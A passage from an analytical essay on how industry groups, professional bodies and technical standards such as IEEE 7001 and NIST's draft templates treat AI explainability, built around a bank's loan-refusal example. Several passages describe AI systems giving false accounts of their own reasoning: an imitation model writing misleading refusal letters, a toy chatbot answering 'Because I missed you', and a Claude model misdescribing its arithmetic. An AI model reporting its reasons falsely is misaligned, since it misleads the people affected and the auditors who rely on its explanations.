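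The post-deployment limit is partly meant to protect trade secrets. ITI says that companies should not have to disclose sensitive intellectual property or source code, and that any request for code should state who needs it and why. It adds that source code would not reveal how a system reached a decision. This is largely right for learned models, where the code matters less than the parameters. But "sensitive IP" is broad enough that a company could also use it to refuse to let an auditor run the model.

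ITI's most substantial concession is its support for a legal right. It favours laws that let users request clear information about a decision that harmed their fundamental rights, and challenge the decision "as appropriate". The refused applicant may not benefit, for two reasons:

- ITI defines a user as whoever ultimately interacts with or utilises the system. If a loan officer operates the model, the officer is the user and the applicant is merely the person it assesses. ITI probably means to include her, because it compares the right to privacy laws that protect people whose data a machine has processed, but a bank could argue otherwise.
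- She has no fundamental right to a loan. She does have a right not to suffer discrimination, but without the reasons for the refusal she may be unable to tell whether the bank discriminated against her. If she must show harm to her rights before she can get the information, the right helps least where she needs it most.

ITI's AI Accountability Framework of 2024 addresses companies directly. It sets out seven baseline practices that, according to Burgan, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, developers and deployers should use and already do. One is "explanation and disclosure practices" that give end-users a basic understanding of the system and let them know when they are interacting with AI. A company that told its users nothing would breach this, but the bank's general leaflet would be enough to comply. The practice therefore requires less than ITI had been willing to see in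 law two years earlier, which was information about individual decisions.

ITI's 2025 paper on AI agents again advises governments. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the paper recommends a risk-based approach that adapts existing frameworks such as NIST's and includes transparency between companies in the supply chain.

### One company's stronger statement

IBM, a member of the Partnership, goes much further on its own website. *Explainability*, its guidance page for design teams, quotes a company statement that firms "must be able to explain what went into their algorithm's recommendations" and that if they can't, "their systems shouldn't be on the market".

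Under other rules on the page, users should be able to ask at any time why a system is doing what it is doing. For highly sensitive decisions, the system "must" be able to give a sufficient explanation of its recommendation, including the data and reasoning behind it. Teams should keep a record of the system's decision processes and allow others to verify them. A system that recommended refusing a loan but could not give a reason would clearly break these rules.

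In less extreme cases the statement is hard to apply, because "what went into" a recommendation could mean either the kinds of data the system used, which almost any company can list, or the causes of the particular recommendation. Under the second reading, the statement would bar many deep neural networks from sale, and IBM is itself one of the 13 foundation-model providers in the Partnership's 2026 report. IBM also allows exceptions. It accepts that users may not have access to the full decision process in some situations, such as financial investment algorithms, and asks teams whether they need to hide parts of the process for security or intellectual-property reasons.

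The table applies the first two conditions of enforceability to the main texts.

| Text | Who should act | Which systems | What they should do | Could a company breach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI, seventh tenet | Members | All AI | Believe that understanding is important | No |
| Partnership on AI, ABOUT ML | Employees who favour documentation | Machine learning | Promote and keep documentation | No |
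| Partnership on AI, 2024 checklist for restricted access | Model providers | The most capable foundation models | Test interpretability internally | Yes, by running no test |
| ITI, 2022 principles | Lawmakers, who would then bind mainly deployers | High-risk uses | Legislate for post hoc explanations | Not without a law |
| ITI, 2024 framework, as Burgan describes it | Developers and deployers | AI systems with end-users | Give users a basic understanding | Yes, by telling them nothing |
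| IBM | Companies and design teams | All AI, with stricter rules for sensitive decisions | Explain recommendations or stay off the market | Yes, in clear cases |

### Are the duties weak in order to keep the law away?

Critics of self-regulation suspect that companies adopt ethics principles to forestall legislation. Legislators see less urgency in passing a law when companies can point to principles they have already adopted, and vague principles require little of the companies in the meantime.

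ITI's record gives the charge some support. It published its 2022 principles while European legislators were debating the AI Act, and asked lawmakers to avoid pre-deployment duties and prescriptive detail. When it released the 2024 framework, its vice-president of policy called it a guide that policymakers could build on. By then, according to Burgan, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills but passed no concrete legislation. But ITI also endorsed a legal right to information, which an organisation set on preventing legislation would be unlikely to do. It seems to have been trying to narrow the law, as trade associations usually do.

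The charge fits the Partnership less well. Lyons told Congress that it was not a lobbying organisation and that for-profit and non-profit members had equal representation on its board. Companies may still influence it, since they supplied 53% of its revenue according to its 2025 review, and a weak tenet can be useful to them whatever its drafters intended. But the Partnership has not presented its guidance as a substitute for law. It designed the 2023 guidance to complement regulation, and its *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* (2026) describes 2026 as the year when transparency obligations "stop being aspirational and start being enforceable". The tenet's wording can't settle whether the charge is true, because a sincere compromise among so many members might have produced the same wording. Better evidence would be a legislature that dropped a duty to explain because a consortium's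 principles already covered it.

The consortia argue in their defence that their members and the uses of AI are too varied for strict wording. Wording that the BBC, JPMorganChase and UNICEF can all accept has to suit news recommendations, loans and humanitarian aid. ITI similarly argued, in comments to NIST on a draft about explainable AI, that a prescriptive "one size fits all" approach would be hard to apply to applications that differ so much in sensitivity, risk and benefit.

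This is a good argument against a single strict rule for every system, but a poor one against strict rules for particular uses. The Partnership has itself described a way to write such rules. After a meeting between NIST and companies in its network, Partnership on AI endorsed "profiles" for documentation standards, in which a common template would fix the shared fields and definitions and each sector would specify how they apply to its own work. Members could treat explanations in the same way. A profile for lending could require the bank to tell each refused applicant which facts most affected the decision, while a profile for spam filters could require no explanation.

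## What do professional bodies ask of their members?

Industry consortia address companies, but a professional body's members are individuals, so the body can in principle place a duty on the engineer who built a bank's credit model. The computing society ACM, which had about 100,000 members in 2021, has written a good deal about explanations in policy statements, but these bind nobody. The code of ethics that every member commits to has no principle on explainability. Doctors, lawyers and actuaries mostly use AI that somebody else built, and their professional bodies instead ask them to understand a tool well enough before relying on it.

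### ACM's statements of 2017 and 2022

ACM's American and European policy committees approved a statement on algorithmic transparency and accountability in 2017. ACM's *Comments in Response to RFI on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021) reprint it in full. The 2022 statement by Baeza-Yates and Matthews is the successor to the 2017 statement.

| | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
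| Who should explain | "Systems and institutions" that use algorithmic decision-making | Managers of algorithmic systems |
| How strong is the request? | "Encouraged" | "Encouraged" |
| What they should produce | Explanations of procedures and specific decisions | Information on procedures and specific decisions, as distinct from rationalisations |
| Where it matters most | Public policy | Systems with high impact, including credit |
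| Trade secrets | Can justify giving only "qualified and authorized individuals" access to training data | Can justify giving only qualified people access, but not limiting third-party scrutiny |
| Records | Enough for an audit | Enough for an audit and for others to replicate the results |
| Decisions that nobody can explain in detail | The institution is responsible | The organisation is accountable, and answers for the entire system as deployed |

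In both versions ACM only "encouraged" explanation, so a bank that never gave a reason for a refusal would have breached neither. The 2022 text at least names people who could act on the encouragement, which a system cannot do. ACM asks them for "information", which is looser than "explanations", but the new warning against rationalisations more than makes up for that.

ACM is firmer about records. Managers "should ensure" that data, models, algorithms and decisions are on file for auditors. Matthews, one of the lead authors, had earlier explained this emphasis in *Patterns and Antipatterns, Principles, and Pitfalls* (2020), which describes the 2017 principles as a way to enable human oversight, so that others can inspect a system and compare it with specific ethical standards. On that view records come first, since an auditor with a full record can work out later why the bank refused the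 applicant, though this helps the applicant only if somebody orders an audit.

The 2022 statement also recommends tiers, with higher demands for transparency on systems that have more impact, such as those used in credit, hiring and housing. When ACM (2022) announced the statement, it rejected a "one size fits all" approach, as ITI had. Tiers are a better alternative than letting each company decide for itself. But ACM did not define the tiers, so a bank in the top tier still cannot tell how much it has to disclose.

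The change on trade secrets helps the applicant most. Under the 2017 wording, the firm that supplied the bank's model could decide whom to authorise, and so could turn away a critical researcher. In 2022 ACM dropped "authorized" and asked developers to facilitate third-party testing in the public interest. Developers could do this by giving outsiders an interface for querying the model and by deleting contract terms that discourage them from publishing the results. A researcher could use the interface to vary an applicant's income and credit history separately and see which one changed the estimate.

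Both statements hold an organisation responsible for decisions it cannot explain in detail. This stops the bank from blaming the model, but it also accepts that some decisions will go unexplained. That may do little harm if the bank is actually held responsible, because having to pay for mistakes it can't explain gives it a reason to choose a readable model. Baeza-Yates and Matthews say that a more explainable system may be preferable when the impact is high, and that in many cases explainability doesn't reduce accuracy.

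ACM does not claim that the statement will be enough. It calls the nine principles "inspirational" and says market forces are unlikely to make companies properly weigh risks to others when their own interests differ. It therefore wants public policy "to require, or at least encourage" impact assessments and levels of explainability for different classes of systems.

### Chatbots and agents

ACM did not strengthen its request for explanations when generative AI arrived. ACM SIGAI's *GenAI* (2023), a post from the society's interest group on AI, reports that ACM's principles of June 2023 adapted four of the nine from 2022 (transparency, auditability and contestability, environmental impacts, and security and privacy). They reaffirmed the other five as originally worded, including interpretability and explainability, so the managers of a chatbot are only "encouraged" to try to explain its answers.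 The same document warned that existing ways of avoiding harm from generative AI "likely will not suffice". ACM may have had a good reason not to demand more, since a chatbot's answer is much harder to explain than a credit score.

ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025) announces a brief on AI agents from its European policy committee. The committee wants controls that work while an agent is running, partly to ensure interpretability, and asks legislators to amend the EU's AI Act. Continuous control makes sense for systems that can revise their own plans, because an account of how an agent worked at release may not describe what it does a month later. But this is again a request to governments, and it places no new duties on ACM's members.

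### What the engineer owes

The ACM Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct, which ACM (2018) adopted in June of that year, addresses individuals directly. Four of its duties bear on explanations:

- Members should disclose a system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems to "the appropriate parties". Deliberately false or misleading claims violate the Code.
- They should take "extraordinary care" over risks in machine-learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess it frequently or not deploy it.
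- They should report signs of risks that might cause harm, and may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing.
- They should tell an employer or client when they lack the expertise for a task.

Suppose an engineer at the firm that supplied the bank's model discovers that the refusal letters come from an imitation model, so the applicant's letter cites her credit history instead of her income. If the engineer keeps producing the letters, she is making false claims and violates the Code. She should tell her employer, and probably the bank. If both ignore her, the Code lets her reveal confidential evidence of a violation, but only to appropriate authorities, so she could not reveal it to the applicant.

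Her manager may be in breach even without knowing that the letters are false, because ACM tells leaders not to set up processes that "deliberately or negligently" violate the Code. A manager who never checked whether the imitation model gave the true reasons would find it hard to deny negligence.

The Code's ban on false explanations is much clearer than any duty to provide true ones. Suppose the bank sends no reasons at all. The engineer has told the bank that nobody can explain individual estimates, and the bank uses the model anyway. She has met her duty to disclose limitations. One could argue that she should also oppose the model's deployment, because nobody can predict the risks of a model that nobody understands. But careful testing can show how often the model will be wrong without showing why, and that might be enough to satisfy the Code.

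The engineering society IEEE has a similar gap between its guidance and its code. The first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), from an IEEE initiative on autonomous and intelligent systems, says that the basis of a particular decision should always be discoverable and that systems should provide an unambiguous rationale for every decision. This goes well beyond ACM's encouragement, and read literally it would rule out many deep neural networks. The document does not say who must be able to discover the basis, so a bank might argue that it is enough if an investigator with its records can. It also asks the makers of a system to specify what its operators need to know, and the operators to have that knowledge. IEEE offered the document as guidance and later turned part of it into a technical standard, IEEE 7001.

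The IEEE Code of Ethics, which the society last revised substantially in 2020, is closer to ACM's. Members agree to be honest and realistic in their claims, to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public, and to accept technical work only if they are qualified or have disclosed their limitations. They also agree to improve people's understanding of what technologies, including intelligent systems, can do. A public lecture on credit scoring would serve that last aim, even if the lecturer's employer never explained why it refused anyone credit. Under this code too, the engineer would be wrong to write the false letter but could stay silent about the true reason.

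### Doctors and the tools they buy

Doctors have to decide whether to follow an AI tool's advice about a patient, usually without having helped build the tool. In June 2025 the American Medical Association, the largest physicians' organisation in the United States, adopted a policy on explainable clinical tools. The supporting report by the AMA's science council calls explainability fundamentally a question of "physician autonomy". A doctor who can see a tool's reasons can treat its output as a recommendation and reject it. Without those reasons, the doctor may feel compelled to act on a conclusion whose origin and accuracy no one present can judge.

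According to *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* (Robeznieks, 2025), the delegates agreed that explainable tools, backed by data on safety and efficacy, should be the norm in clinical use. Exceptions should be rare, justified and backed by the same data. An explanation counts only if a qualified human can interpret and act on it. A developer's concern for its intellectual property should not outweigh the need for explainability.

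The policy is unusual in specifying who should decide whether a tool is explainable. Only independent third parties, such as regulators or medical specialty societies, should decide, and the AMA said in its announcement that nobody should rely on the developer's claims. Most industry frameworks leave that decision to the company.

However, the policy does not require any regulator or society to issue verdicts, and it gives no method for reaching them. Specialty societies would also have a conflict of interest. A society of radiologists, for example, would be judging scan-reading tools that might take over part of its members' work.

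The test itself has a gap, because a doctor can interpret and act on a false explanation. Suppose a tool highlights a shadow on a lung scan as the reason for its diagnosis, when it was responding to the type of scanner. The explanation is clear and suggests an obvious next step, so it appears to pass the test. An independent judge might insist on checking that the shadow influenced the diagnosis, but the test's wording doesn't require this.

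Some would say that doctors don't need explanations if trials show that a tool works. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully knowing how it acts. If patients do better with an opaque tool, withholding it will harm some of them. The AMA's council takes this argument seriously. It doubts whether explainable AI is feasible for medical applications, and suggests that medicine draw on its experience with "other unexplainable phenomena".

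A trial measures how a tool performs across many patients, but a doctor also needs to know whether it is wrong about the one she is treating. A true explanation can help. If the tool relied on a shadow that she knows is an old scar, she can overrule it. The delegates' compromise seems reasonable. They always require the safety data, almost always require an explanation as well, and do not accept explainability as a substitute for evidence such as randomised trials.

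This policy guides what the association lobbies for, so a developer that ignores it isn't breaking a commitment. A standing AMA policy from 2024, reprinted in the association's proposed resolution *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), states that "voluntary compliance is not sufficient" and calls for national rules.

The 2024 policy also lists eleven kinds of information that a developer should disclose before a sale, including the tool's limitations, training data and validation. If the developer withholds this information, doctors "should carefully consider" whether to use the tool. The policy is stricter about generative AI, which doctors should use only when the developer has provided adequate information. The list does not include an explanation of how the tool reaches a particular output. A doctor could therefore satisfy the 2024 policy while using a thoroughly tested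 black box, but the 2025 policy would allow this only as a rare exception.

A doctor can decline to use a tool only if the hospital permits it, so the AMA opposes rules by hospitals, insurers or governments that make using AI a condition of a doctor's licence, participation or payment. If a mandate to use a tool prevents doctors from reducing the risk, the AMA wants whoever imposed the mandate to be liable.

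The association asks more of health insurers than of its own members. Henry (2026), in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, reports that the association will seek laws on insurers that use AI to deny coverage. These laws would require the insurer to give the doctor and patient the "specific clinical logic, evidence-based sources and version history" of the tool. Auditors would examine the tool at least once a year and after any material change. For tools that doctors themselves use, the association resolved at the same meeting to "recognize and promote" transparency and explainability.

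The demand may be partly self-interested, since doctors lose time and money to insurers' denials. But it is well designed, and a similar rule for banks would help the refused applicant. She would learn the logic behind her refusal and which version of the model produced it, so an auditor would know which version to examine even if the bank had since replaced it.

### Lawyers can check the answer

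The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies the profession's existing model rules to generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool they use can and cannot do, and they have to keep that understanding up to date. They do not have to become experts in the technology and may get this understanding from someone with more expertise.

How much of the output a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. In the opinion's example, a lawyer uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts. She may not need to read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set by reading those contracts and finding the summaries accurate. In a court filing, she must check that the authorities she cites are real and support her argument, because these tools sometimes invent cases. She also needs to know what happens to the text she enters.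 If the tool learns from it, she needs the client's informed consent before entering confidential information, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough.

The lawyer can do all of this without knowing why the model produced one sentence rather than another. That is reasonable for most legal work, because she can check the answer itself, for example by confirming that a judgment exists and supports her point.

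Nobody can check the bank's 31% in this way, because a bank that refuses an applicant never finds out whether she would have repaid. A person who relies on such an estimate has a much greater need to understand the model that produced it.

### What the actuary owes

Actuaries are used to this difficulty because they estimate losses that may not appear for years. In the United States, their modelling standard is ASOP 56, which the Actuarial Standards Board put into effect in October 2020. It covers models in general, not only AI. An actuary who presents a model's results should understand the important aspects of the model, such as its basic operation, what it depends on, which inputs it is most sensitive to, and any significant known weaknesses.

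Under ASOP 56, an actuary who uses a model built by someone else should make a reasonable attempt to gain a basic understanding of its original purpose, general operation, main sensitivities, strengths and limitations. If she has only a limited ability to get this information or to understand how the model works, she should disclose how far she relied on it.

Suppose the bank hires an actuary to forecast losses on its loans and advise on the 20% cut-off using the supplier's model. She asks what data the supplier trained the model on and learns that it included few past customers with low incomes. She varies the inputs one at a time and finds that the estimates depend heavily on income and barely on credit history. This gives her a fair general explanation of the model, and she can warn the bank that the model's estimates for low earners rest on little evidence.

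She also knows enough to see that a letter attributing the bank's decision to credit history is probably false. But her assignment is to forecast losses, and ASOP 56 does not require her to compare her findings with what the bank tells applicants. Unless someone shows her the letters, her knowledge does not help the applicant.

If the supplier refuses to answer questions and limits her tests, she can still use the model, but she would state in her report that she could not examine how it works. The bank that receives the report can accept the risk and continue refusing people. She can therefore disclose that she doesn't understand the model instead of having to understand it, much as the lawyer can rely on testing.

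Even so, the actuary's duty is easier to check than the duties in ACM's statements. Another actuary can ask her which inputs matter most and how she knows, and will soon find out whether she understands the model. Her caveat also means the bank's managers cannot later say that nobody warned them. But they can avoid the caveat by giving the forecasting to a data scientist, who need not belong to any professional body.

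## Can explainability be written as a testable requirement?

A technical standard can set requirements for a system regardless of who built it, whereas a professional body can reach only its members. IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, is the most direct attempt to do this for explanations. IEEE (2022) published it in March 2022 after more than five years of work. Its working group had to turn the principle in *Ethically Aligned Design* that decisions should be discoverable into requirements an assessor could test.

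The IEEE standard covers software as well as robots. To explain why it is needed, IEEE cites failures such as a credit-scoring mistake that causes a bank to reject a loan application. IEEE sets requirements that a system "shall" meet but gives developers no advice on how to meet them. The 2021 edition is still current, and IEEE does not appear to have amended it.

### Five groups, each with its own scale

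IEEE 7001 scores a system separately for each of the five groups with a claim to transparency, from users to expert witnesses, on a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Each level describes a property, such as having a manual, and the assessor decides only whether the system demonstrably has it.

Winfield and colleagues, who drafted the standard, chose this test because nobody can measure transparency the way they measure energy consumption. They set level 1 at what a well-designed system of 2021 would usually have, or what its developer could easily add. They deliberately set the higher levels beyond normal practice, and some of these levels depended on research still under way.

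The table gives the levels for users. The robot versions are the abbreviated ones from Winfield and colleagues. The general versions come from *Mind The Gap* by Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024), who used an August 2021 draft and found that it did not differ significantly from the published text for their purposes.

| Level | Robots | All systems | What the bank might offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | Accessible information with scenarios and general principles | A leaflet on credit scoring |
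| 2 | An interactive version of the manual, or a simulation | Interactive training material | An online simulator with invented applicants |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A brief, immediate explanation of the latest activity | A button on the refusal notice that gives the reason |
| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | A brief, immediate explanation of what the system does in a given situation | A way to ask whether a higher income would change the result |
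| 5 | Not defined | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user | A running commentary as she fills in the form |

These levels are not cumulative, so the bank could install the button without ever printing the leaflet. For accident investigators, each level from 3 upwards adds to the one before. The robot versions are:

1. a device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident;
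2. a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, users' commands and the robot's physical actions;
3. a log that follows an existing open or industry standard and also records high-level decisions;
4. the reasons for those decisions, in the same log;
5. tools that help investigators to visualise the log.

A credit model has no surroundings to film, but the rest applies well. At level 2 the bank would log the facts about the applicant and the 31% estimate, at level 3 the refusal, and at level 4 her low income as the reason.

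The other scales have less to do with explanations. A system reaches level 1 for the public by identifying itself as a machine. Certifiers start with documents on how the developer tested the system, and at higher levels may get the source code and details of the training data. The lawyers' scale is largely about the company, including its quality management and ethical governance, so a well-run bank could score 4 on that scale without explaining any of its refusals.

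### A toy and a cleaning robot

A developer can use IEEE 7001 to assess an existing system or to specify a new one. Winfield and colleagues work through a fictional example of each. The assessment example is RoboTED, a teddy bear with cameras for eyes, motorised limbs and an internet-connected chatbot. The specification example is a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes, which nextVac, a maker of domestic models, wants to design.

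| Group | RoboTED, as assessed | nextVac's cleaner, as specified |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2: a manual for parents and an online visual guide | 1 and 2: a manual and an online visual guide |
| Public | 1: it announces itself as a robot when it wakes | 1 and 2: lights and sounds show what it is doing, and people can find out what data it stores |
| Certifiers | 2: a toy-safety certificate and descriptions of the system and its validation | 3: a safety certificate, similar descriptions and a simulation |
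| Investigators | 2: a time-stamped log | 3: a log that includes high-level decisions |
| Lawyers | 2: an ethical risk assessment | 4: a quality certificate, a risk assessment, ethical governance and audit trails |

An earlier ethical risk assessment found that it would be all but impossible to investigate an accident involving RoboTED without a log, and the transparency assessment assumes that the manufacturer added one in response. Without the log, the toy would have scored 0 for investigators, and anyone who saw the scores would have noticed the gap immediately.

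nextVac also records why it does not need some of the higher levels. Its cleaner has only a few behaviours, which the lights and sounds indicate, so users don't need a "why" function. It doesn't learn, so the company considers it unnecessary to log reasons. A bank would struggle to write the same justification for a model that learned from past customers.

One of nextVac's requirements may have been impossible to meet at the time. Level 3 for investigators requires a log that follows an existing standard, and Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that no such standard existed for robots in general. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) later mentions a draft open specification for an "Ethical Black Box", but it is for social robots, so it may not suit a vacuum cleaner.

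### How little is enough to comply

A system complies with IEEE 7001 if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so the bank could comply just by publishing its leaflet. Winfield and colleagues think the minimum might be adequate for some harmless uses, but they warn that simply calling a system compliant would be misleading. The proper description gives the level for every group. For this bank, it might be 1 for users and 0 for everyone else, and a regulator would learn much more from those levels than from the word "compliant".

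IEEE does not set the level a lender should reach. Winfield and colleagues leave that to an ethical risk assessment and suggest using the method in BS 8611, a British standard. A lender that carries out its own assessment can conclude that refusing loans is low-risk and that a leaflet is enough.

An appendix to the standard describes a loan company that wants to be more open with applicants about its credit-scoring decisions. According to Schor and colleagues, IEEE recommends levels 1 to 3 for users in this scenario. The scenario is only an example, so it doesn't bind real lenders. The recommendation also omits level 4, which might be the most useful to a refused applicant. At level 3 she would learn that her income was too low, but at level 4 she could ask what the company would do if she earned 5,000 more.

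A standard that covers both teddy bears and credit scores could hardly set one threshold for both. IEEE intended the standard as an "umbrella" from which others could develop narrower ones. A standard for lending could have made the "why" function and the logged reasons compulsory, but IEEE's page for the working group lists no active projects.

### A "why" button that gives the wrong reason

Checking for presence works well for a manual or a log, because an assessor can open the log and see whether the entries have time stamps, but it works badly for explanations. An assessor who presses the "why" button and gets an answer has shown only that the button works. The bank could connect the button to the imitation model, which would give the applicant's short credit history as the reason, and still appear to reach level 3.

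IEEE defines transparency as truthful information, so a strict assessor could object that a false answer should not count. That seems right, but the assessor would still need a way to find out that the answer was false. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* distinguishes a standard specification, an explicit set of requirements, from a standard test method, a definitive procedure for producing a result. IEEE 7001 supplies the requirement for explanations, but the presence test does not establish whether they are true.

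This mattered less in 2021, when few robots could answer such questions. Winfield and colleagues described levels 3 and 4 for users as beyond the state of the art in robotics, although researchers were developing methods. Today's language models can answer both kinds of question fluently, whether or not they have any information about what caused the behaviour. The Claude model that claimed to carry the one when adding 36 and 59 would have passed a presence test.

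RoboTED already has a chatbot. Suppose something presses the toy's touch sensor, the toy shuffles towards a child, and the child asks why. If the chatbot replies "Because I missed you", the toy has demonstrated a "why" function and would go up a level, even though the answer is false and makes the toy more deceptive. The answer also worsens two hazards from the risk assessment: the child may come to believe the robot cares about them, and may trust it too much.

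The drafters saw part of this problem. They debated whether a raw log was enough or whether the system had to put the information in context, since the system could introduce errors when interpreting it. They also cite research in which explanations made people over-confident in a model. They decided to let risk assessments determine the appropriate level, which helps a careful manufacturer but doesn't expose a false answer.

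Answers to "What would you do if … ?" are easier to test because they are predictions. Suppose the real model would have approved the applicant on a higher income. The imitation model, which looks only at credit history, would predict that the extra income makes no difference. An assessor could submit the same application to the real system with the higher income and catch the error. IEEE could strengthen level 4 considerably by requiring a sample of such trials. Level 3 is harder to fix this way, because a statement about why something happened doesn't always imply a testable prediction.

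### Designers' doubts, and who has used the standard

In late 2021, Schor and colleagues tested the user levels on people who would have to apply them. They surveyed 40 people who design, build or manage algorithmic systems, and interviewed 22 of them. Each interviewee considered one of levels 1 to 3 in one of the standard's scenarios, either credit scoring or content moderation on a video site. Four thought the level appropriate, and half thought it appropriate only under certain conditions. Everyone who discussed credit scoring found their level incomplete, unrealistic or unsuited to the situation. One product manager in finance complained that level 1 would leave refused applicants with no idea how to improve their score.

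Some of this criticism is unfair to IEEE, because several interviewees wanted to know what a transparent interface should look like, and the standard never offered design advice. A software engineer with 30 years' experience made a more damaging point about level 1. He said he could not answer yes or no when asked whether he had provided accessible information, because the level did not specify who the users were or what they needed to know. If he is right, even the easiest level is less testable than it looks. He also imagined a malicious engineer who had three or four reasons for refusing a loan and gave the applicant the most offensive one, while still fully complying with the specification.

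The survey also casts doubt on the order of the levels. IEEE expects each level to typically be more challenging than the last. Half of the respondents rated interactive training material (level 2) as difficult to provide, but only about a third said the same of the "why" function (level 3). A higher score may therefore reflect less work. However, the sample was small and mostly European. The respondents were also judging difficulty in general, so they may have been thinking of a function that produces an explanation, whether or not it is true.

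Eighteen of the 22 interviewees used no standards when designing the parts of a system that users see. That says little about IEEE 7001 itself, which was still a draft at the time. Since then, most of the public evidence consists of references to it:

- *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes it as a tool for assessing systems and specifying requirements.
- The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists it among standards to consider, in *Principle 2 Appropriate Transparency and Explainability*, part of a guide to British AI principles.
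- IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* says that it complements the association's own certification programme.

Specialists can also overlook the IEEE standard with testable levels. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, compared seven standards, guidelines and laws, and found that their requirements differed considerably and were often vague. The IEEE standard it included was instead IEEE 7000, which covers ethics in the design process.

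No developer appears to have published an IEEE 7001 assessment of a real product. Companies may be using the standard privately, for instance to write specifications for suppliers. But unless companies publish their scores, customers can't use them to compare products.

### A catalogue of methods

ISO/IEC TS 6254, the specification that accepts justifications as explanations, describes how to build a system but leaves developers to decide what they need, whereas IEEE tells developers what a system must have but not how to build it. Although TS 6254 is called a technical specification, it offers guidance rather than requirements for systems to meet.

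It begins with what different people want from explanations, including developers, auditors, regulators and the people a system affects. It then goes through the life of a system from inception to retirement, and classifies methods by properties such as the expertise of the audience and the completeness of the explanation. The longest part is a catalogue of methods, which ISO/IEC do not claim is exhaustive:

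- empirical analysis, such as studying a system's errors;
- post hoc methods, for both individual and general explanations;
- inherently interpretable components, including "legible models";
- methods that depend on the system's architecture or task, such as having it generate a rationale as an additional output;
- methods for explaining data.

One annex compares the methods' properties and another covers their concerns and limitations. If the bank's engineers consulted these at the design stage, they might choose an interpretable model and not need the imitation. But they could also pick the cheapest post hoc method and ignore the annex on limitations without breaching any requirement.

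A bank could use the two documents together, taking the level it needs from IEEE 7001 and a method from TS 6254, though it would still need its own test of whether the explanations were true. Cost is a minor obstacle. IEEE offers its standard free through an access programme, while ISO/IEC charge 204 Swiss francs for theirs, which is little for a bank but may deter an applicant who wants to know what the bank's claim means.

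### NIST's draft templates

NIST's July 2026 draft *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) proposes standard templates for documenting datasets and models, with fields marked as required, recommended or optional. Using the templates is voluntary, but a developer who claims that a document conforms to them must have met every requirement. Anyone can check whether the required fields are included by reading the document, without access to the model.

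Explainability is not among the requirements. The basic template for models has eight fields, none of them about explanations, and requires only the one that identifies the model. A more detailed default profile adds "Explainability and Interpretability" as an optional entry, for any efforts to make the model's outputs understandable to people. The profile requires a version number for the document, but a developer can conform without publishing anything about explanations. Because the entry covers efforts rather than results, a developer could also fill it by reporting methods that failed.

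The draft would still make missing disclosures easier to notice. If a document includes information that belongs in one of the template's fields, the developer must put it there or refer to it there. So if a document conforms to the default profile and has no explainability entry, a reader can conclude that the developer has disclosed no explainability efforts in that document.

Accuracy is recommended rather than required. Amironesei and Dunietz say that documentation "should" be factual, and the draft uses "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements. A developer who described an explainability programme that didn't exist would clearly have ignored the recommendation, but it is less clear whether the document would fail to conform. It arguably would, because an entry must contain information that matches the field's description, and a made-up account does not describe any actual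 efforts.

Much of this could change for particular industries, because the draft lets anyone write a stricter profile of the kind the Partnership on AI endorsed. A profile for lending could make the explainability entry compulsory.

A more serious limitation is that the templates cover a model's architecture and parameters but not the complete system around it. At the bank, the credit model produced the estimate of 31%, a separate cut-off turned it into a refusal, and the imitation model supplied the reason in the letter. The credit model's documentation could be complete and accurate without mentioning the cut-off or the letters, so a reader would not learn that the stated reasons came from a different model.

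NIST left out entire systems because it judged practices for documenting them less mature. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, disagreed. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the group argued that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, and pointed to several research frameworks for documenting systems. It asked NIST to commit to covering entire systems in future work.

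NIST accepted comments until 16 September 2026 for a revision that may be the final one. It then plans to submit the document to INCITS, which could propose it to the international subcommittee that prepared TS 6254. If the subcommittee takes it on, NIST will be one of many participants, and the others could make the explainability entry compulsory or remove it.

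## Can anyone check that an explanation is true?

An assessor using IEEE 7001 can confirm that a bank's "why" button produces an answer. Checking whether the answer is true requires a different test, which is hard to design because even a simple decision can have several correct explanations.

### One refusal, several correct answers

Suppose a bank uses a readable rule that refuses a loan if the applicant has both a low income and a short credit history, and approves it otherwise. An applicant has both, so the bank refuses her. How much did each factor contribute, if a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0?

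One method changes one factor at a time. The applicant would get the loan with either a higher income or a longer history. Either change moves the result from 1 (refused) to 0 (approved), so each factor has an effect of 1. The effects add up to 2, although there was only one refusal.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide responsibility for the refusal among the factors. The calculation starts with a comparison applicant whom the bank approves, who has a good income and a long history. It then swaps in the real applicant's facts one at a time and records how much each swap changes the result. Because the order of the swaps matters, the calculation is repeated for every possible order. A factor's Shapley value is the average change from swapping it in.

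The two factors can be added in two orders. If the low income is added first, nothing changes, because the long history still secures the loan. Adding the short history then causes the refusal, so income contributes 0 and history contributes 1. In the other order, history contributes 0 and income contributes 1. Each factor's Shapley value is the average of its two contributions, (0 + 1) / 2 = ½.

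The last method removes the factors in sequence, without averaging. If the bank first raises the refused applicant's income, the refusal disappears and lengthening her history afterwards changes nothing, so the method attributes the refusal entirely to income. If the bank lengthens her history first, the method attributes the refusal entirely to history.

| Method | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
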